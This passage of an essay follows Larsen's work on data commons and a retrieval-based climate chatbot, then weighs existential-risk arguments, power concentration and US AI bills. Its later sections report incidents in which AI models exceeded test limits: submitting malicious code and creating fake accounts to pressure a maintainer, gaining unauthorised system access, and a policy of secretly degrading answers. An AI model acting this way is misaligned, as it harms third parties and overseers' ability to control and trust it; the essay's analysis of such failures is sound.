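Kathleen Siminyu, who collected Kiswahili recordings for Common Voice, described the problem that came to dominate Larsen's next job. She valued Common Voice because anyone could build on it, but that included the largest companies. Investors were telling African startups that Whisper already handled Kiswahili, so there was nothing left to fund. Her network was considering sharing its datasets with local startups but not with Big Tech.

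By 2025 that idea had a name, "federated AI commons". On 26 May Larsen was one of four speakers on a panel at the re:publica conference in Berlin. The programme text, *Governing and sustaining the AI Commons* (2025), accuses Big Tech of taking data from communities and the open web "without giving back to the maintenance of these resources". It objects equally to the reaction of creators who use copyright to lock up their work, which it says threatens the open movement. It proposes federated AI commons as a way between the two. That is the panel's shared position, and Larsen's own contribution may have differed. The subtitle, about finding models "to pass the pilot phase", acknowledges that such projects seldom grow.

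The Open Knowledge Foundation, where Larsen was working by then, had helped to define open data. It has since changed its focus to data commons, meaning data that a community holds and governs under its own rules. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez explain this change in *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* (2026), arguing that open data is not sustainable for many communities unless they gain more control over who makes money and gains power from it. They interviewed 26 people in 12 countries who work with local government data, open science or open graphic design, and used the interviews to derive a list of collective rights, including rights to low-tech tools, AI built for local conditions and "civic agency in AI".

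Larsen's role in the report is unclear. The page for the Open Knowledge Foundation's *The Tech People Want Online Summit* (2025), where the authors presented the study, lists her as "Editor & Co-author". The 2026 edition lists only Ana Méndez de Andés and Semra Sonmez as authors and credits Larsen and three others with editorial review. She evidently worked on the argument, but its claims should be attributed to the two authors.

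Open data in the original sense is free for anyone to use for any purpose, and a community that sets conditions gives that up. A student or a two-person startup may have to go without the data, while a large company can hire lawyers to negotiate a licence or find the material elsewhere. The report's rights also need somebody with the power to enforce them, which again means the courts and regulators that Mutemi relied on.

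### Building smaller

In September 2025 the Open Knowledge Foundation launched *The Tech We Want: Read This Before You Build*, a field guide that Larsen edited. According to the foundation, the guide lists eight questions for anyone planning new technology, from "Who are we building this for?" to "Who will maintain it?", and advises teams to slow down, build smaller and listen more.

Its main example is the foundation's own mistake. The first version of its Open Data Editor, a free desktop app that finds errors in datasets, was too complex and technical, and the foundation had lost touch with the app's intended users. The foundation redesigned the app with those users, and journalists, researchers and governments then adopted it. Larsen had said in 2022 that developers tend to imagine users much like themselves. The foundation did this even though it was a non-profit with good intentions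 and no monopoly, which suggests that consulting users is a better remedy than competition.

In May 2026, Larsen wrote a post for the Open Knowledge Foundation about a newer project. She observed that young people who want to learn about climate change will probably ask a major chatbot, and she asked what they would learn. The foundation was working on an alternative with The Climate Academy, which teaches 16- to 19-year-olds about the climate crisis, and #semanticClimate, a citizen science group with many members in India.

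The chatbot answers from one book, *Climate Academy: The Student Guide* by the academy's founder, Matthew Pye. A later post by the Open Knowledge Foundation outlines the process, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software divides the book into sections, and the sections into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and stores the lists in a database.
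3. When a student asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages closest to it. A question about "the planet heating up" can thus find a passage on global warming that uses none of those words.
4. A language model receives the question and the passages, writes an answer from them and cites the section of the book.

A student who doubts the answer can open the cited section and compare, which is impossible when a model answers from its training alone. But this only checks whether the answer agrees with the book. If the book is wrong or out of date, the chatbot will be too. If the software retrieves the wrong passages, the answer may leave out the main point and still cite a real section. The language model can also misread a passage. The project lists "No hallucinations" as an objective, not a finding.

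The foundation does not name the language model, so readers cannot tell whether it comes from one of the companies behind the big chatbots, even though the project is meant as an alternative to them. Readers also cannot judge whether the chatbot avoids using huge amounts of energy and water, as The Climate Academy also wanted.

The choice of book gives the chatbot a point of view. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's summary of a public discussion on 18 May, participants heard that The Climate Academy starts from equity and objects to comparing countries only by the emissions within their borders. The objection is reasonable because a factory's emissions count against the country that hosts it even if all its customers live abroad. But a student who asks which country is most to blame will get an answer shaped by Pye's view. The chatbot's advantage is that students can see its source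 and dispute it.

The foundation's posts on the chatbot contain no test results, although the later one concludes that it "provides reliable information". Larsen was more careful, writing that the partners still had to see how the prototype would fare with students in different countries and asking what it would take "to move past experimentation". A basic test would include questions the book doesn't answer as well as ones it does, to check whether the chatbot admits when it lacks the information. The same questions should also be put to a major chatbot, since that is what students would otherwise use. Participants in the discussion doubted whether a chatbot was the best way to teach with AI.

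### Niches and power

Larsen presents small projects as examples for others and does not claim that they will replace large companies. She told Practical AI in 2022 that when people build something differently, "even if it's on a smaller scale", others realise they had taken the usual way for granted. Mozilla's *IRL* (2023) page similarly describes the guests of season 7 as showing others how it can be done.

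Karya is the best support for this view, because one profitable company that pays well is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can afford to. But its example may not lead competitors to raise their wages, and Husain herself said the market had failed data workers.

Most of these projects serve niches. This suits Te Hiku, whose purpose is to keep a language alive and whose speech recogniser works better for speakers of that language. Power over a large company requires either something the company needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, or a court that can give it orders. Te Hiku has some of this power for as long as good recordings of te reo Māori remain scarce. Mutemi sought it through the courts. The climate chatbot has neither source of power over OpenAI.

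Mozilla's remedies overlap with Larsen's most on data. Common Voice covered just over a hundred languages in 2023, and State Library Victoria now describes it as collecting speech in hundreds of languages and dialects. The library's interview also covers Mozilla Data Collective, Mozilla's marketplace for community data. The idea is close to Te Hiku's licence, but a marketplace exists to make deals, and a guardian may decide that no price is acceptable. Nabiha Syed, who now heads the Mozilla Foundation, is also closer to Larsen's views than Krikorian is. MIT Solve lists "human-scale AI" and "the things we shouldn't build at all" among the subjects of an interview with Syed.

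They differ more over who the remedy is for. Krikorian's is for developers, while the work Larsen has edited starts with people who may never choose a model, such as a moderator, a radio listener or a pupil. Mozilla's approach is more likely to reach millions, because people can adopt a good product without sharing its politics. Larsen's projects rely more on donors and can end when the grants do. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported both the field guide and the work on the chatbot.

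But wider use of open models would not get a moderator in Nairobi a counsellor or a higher wage. She needs a union that the client has to deal with, or a law that binds both the client and the contractor, and neither Krikorian's tools nor Larsen's smaller projects can provide those.

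## 2022 to 2026: her argument and existential risk

Many researchers and some AI executives fear that people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case better laws on outsourcing would matter little. They call this existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Larsen made her clearest comment on the subject in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

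### The "Terminator" question

In Larsen's first interview with Practical AI, Daniel Whitenack asked whether hype about "Terminator" scenarios led people to overlook nearer harms, such as automated weapons or problems in healthcare. Larsen chose to talk about AI's mystique. She said its air of magic and "dark arts" shut people out and served those who use it to exert power, as happens with other forms of specialised knowledge. She wanted people to be able to ask how a system works, how it affects them and what they can do about it. The future she had in mind was everyday life, "not like SciFi future really", with these systems affecting people walking down the street and people who have never been online.

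Critics of extinction talk tend to say that it draws attention from present harms, that it benefits the powerful, and that the danger is unreal. Larsen's answer is closest to the second argument, though it is easy to mistake for all three. She was talking about mystique in general, and her remark hardly applies to somebody who explains step by step how a system might escape control, because that reduces the mystique. Whitenack raised the idea of a distraction. Larsen did say that her team didn't want to get into "Oh, robots…", but she was deciding as an editor what to cover, and she offered no evidence about what the public ignores.

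Larsen did not say that the danger is unreal, and her argument does not imply it. People can profit from talk of a real danger, as arms manufacturers do from talk of war.

Larsen is not known to have commented on existential risk while at Tech Policy Press, and Hendrix did not mention it when he announced her appointment.

### The argument of 2023

The public argument began in earnest in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

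The March letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They called for regulation to enforce transparency and accountability.

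Larsen had asked for much the same in 2022, and her second season of IRL, which began in October 2023, covered the same exploitation. But the four authors also dismissed the feared apocalypse as a fantasy, an opinion that is theirs alone.

The two camps had more in common than their quarrel suggested. The pause letter also made an argument about power, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The extinction statement was easier to criticize, because some of its signatories kept building the systems they had warned about.

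Paul M. Barrett pressed this point in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, published on Tech Policy Press three weeks after Larsen's appointment. Barrett (2026) calls the executives' talk of doom a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves. He argues that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can slow down his own company if he believes AI must slow down.

That is a fair challenge, but a company that slows down alone may lose to rivals that care less about safety. An executive could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to go first, and an outsider couldn't tell him from one who was making excuses. Marketing also doesn't explain why developers discuss doomsday among themselves. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) thought the discussion was perhaps most intense inside the AI companies.

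Barrett does not dismiss the danger. He recalls that he and Hendrix wrote in June 2023 that anyone who fears the most extreme harms should start with guardrails against existing ones, such as cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation. He also gives a small piece of evidence against the idea that worrying about extreme harms distracts people from existing ones. When his neighbours in New Jersey met their member of Congress, they asked about both self-improving machines and the resources that data centres use. Ten days later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also raised both worries in one speech. Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that Guterres warned of a transfer of power to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" and said humanity must govern AI "before it governs us".

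### Why ownership might not matter

The case for existential risk starts with how developers train models. They reward behaviour that scores well, which does not guarantee how a model will behave in situations training did not cover. With a weak model, the result is a wrong answer. A model that can plan, deceive people and break into computers could do great damage, and if it could also stop people from correcting it, the damage might be permanent.

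None of this depends on who owns the model. A couriers' co-operative that trained an equally capable system by the same methods would have the same problem, and it would probably have fewer people to look for it.

Wider access could make matters worse. A company can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of those people will remove the safeguards. Open models are also catching up with closed ones sooner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested models on cyberattacks and related tasks and found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

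Larsen has not answered this argument directly, but her rule that people, not "AI", make the decisions suggests an answer. A model's owners choose what to build, how to test it and when to release it. They also control what outsiders learn when something goes wrong. If a few companies racing each other make those choices in private, concentration of power is one cause of the danger.

### The attack nobody ordered

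A failed safety test in July 2026 bears on both arguments. UK AISI's researchers had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm.

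Nobody had told the model to do this, but people had made it possible. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. The institute had not explicitly told the models what they were not allowed to do online, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

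Larsen's rule therefore holds in part, because the model could not have reached the maintainer without those decisions. But a public body with a safety mission made them, so the open connection can't be blamed on profit or monopoly. The permissions also don't explain the model's conduct, since it did nothing of the kind in 34 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation to look for an explanation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Clearer instructions might have helped, but a lack of information was evidently not the whole problem.

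The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of simulations, OpenAI's newer model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. One would expect these results if ownership made no difference, but also if haste were the cause, because the companies use similar methods and compete with one another. Telling the two explanations apart would require an equally capable model from a laboratory under no commercial pressure, and hardly any such laboratory can afford to train one.

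The incident also falls far short of a loss of control over the future. The model seems to have been trying to complete its assigned task by means that nobody had approved.

An earlier incident reveals more about secrecy. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test, because an evaluation partner had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic did not find out until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident. Staff found the relevant records while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had not concealed the failure, because it did not know about it. It looked again because it expected to show its records to outsiders, and that is a better argument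 for outside scrutiny than an accusation of a cover-up would be.

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. A laboratory can impose such limits, but a customer who wants an AI agent to work online for hours has to give it internet access, so the agent's own behaviour still matters.

### Concentration as a catastrophe

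Some writers now treat the concentration of power as a potential catastrophe in itself. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho asks who will control "those who control the AI". His paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes an unlikely but disastrous scenario. Governments afraid of falling behind exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb other industries and merge with the security state, until they can punish a country or a business by cutting off systems it depends on. Meanwhile, AI and robots take over work and warfare. The people in charge no longer need the rest of the population, so they have little reason to pay for its schools or preserve its democratic institutions. At its most extreme, the scenario leaves most people destitute and possibly dead.

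The first step resembles Larsen's account of Quito, where the government asked little of the gig platforms. The last step is a problem for Larsen's remedies, since a union of data workers has some power because companies need the work, and it loses that power if a model can do the same job. If Carvalho is right, workers have limited time to turn their bargaining power into legal rights.

The economic takeover in his scenario requires that competitors find it hard to catch up, which he acknowledges is a weak point because open models are only months behind. Control of computing power seems to be a stronger barrier than control of any one model. But competition would not stop the rest of the scenario, because a hundred rival companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one.

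*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, combines the two fears. The researcher worries that power will concentrate by default, "whether in the hands of a few entities or the AI itself", and does not want even a well-meaning AI in charge. On this view, making a model obey its owner is not enough, because the owner must also be accountable to somebody.

### Three bills in Congress

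By December 2026, US lawmakers had proposed three bills that address parts of both concerns, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
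|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the accountability Larsen asked for. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, so the public would rely less on a company's search of its own records. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is one answer to the question of compensation that Larsen left open in 2022. The AISI incident shows that assigning liability can be difficult. If the malicious code had done damage, a law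 of this kind would hold Anthropic liable, even though the institute had chosen to run the model without its safeguards. A court would have to decide whether the institute should share the cost.

Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft also has only one Republican backer. The bills, as they describe them, are about what models might do and offer nothing to the people who label the data.

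Safety advocates have begun to ask, as Larsen does, whose interests the rules serve. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. It seemed to him that the company's business interests had won out over its concern for safety.

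### Who may have a powerful model

The hardest disagreement is over access. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could itself do serious harm, the obvious precaution is to let very few people have it, but this also gives those people more power.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that the dangers are real but rejects the precaution. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which a product could secretly give worse answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the main problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He writes that "safety is not secrecy" and points to medicine and aviation, which improved because people could openly challenge assumptions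 and find mistakes.

The comparison with aviation supports only half of his case. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, but authorities also restrict who can fly an airliner. A regulator could likewise require AI companies to report their failures and give outside researchers access, while forbidding the companies to publish the weights of their most capable models. Larsen's demands for transparency and accountability are compatible with that arrangement.

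Her support for community-built AI is harder to reconcile with restrictions on open models. Te Hiku Media could improve its Māori speech recogniser because OpenAI had let anyone download Whisper. A restriction on only the most capable models would not affect a tool like that, but someone has to set the limit. If it stays at a fixed level of ability, general-purpose open models will reach it within months. If it rises with the best closed models, regulators will end up permitting abilities they recently thought too dangerous to release.

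Licensing has a similar drawback. A large company can pay for the tests and lawyers more easily than a small one, so a rule meant to control the leading developers could protect them from competition. But leaving models unlicensed would weaken the government's emergency powers, because an order to halt a model cannot stop the copies people already have.

Konwinski proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share powerful computers and the most advanced models. This would widen access, though not necessarily to everyone. But it would need a lot of public and private money, and he admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies.

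*All Watched Over* draws a warning from the McCarthy period. The Soviet spies in the United States were real, but the country still came to regret the freedoms it gave up to fight them. The comparison works as long as a society can recover from its mistakes, but extinction is permanent, and a model's weights can't be taken back once they are published. Yet if one company or government alone held such systems, people might never be able to remove it from power.
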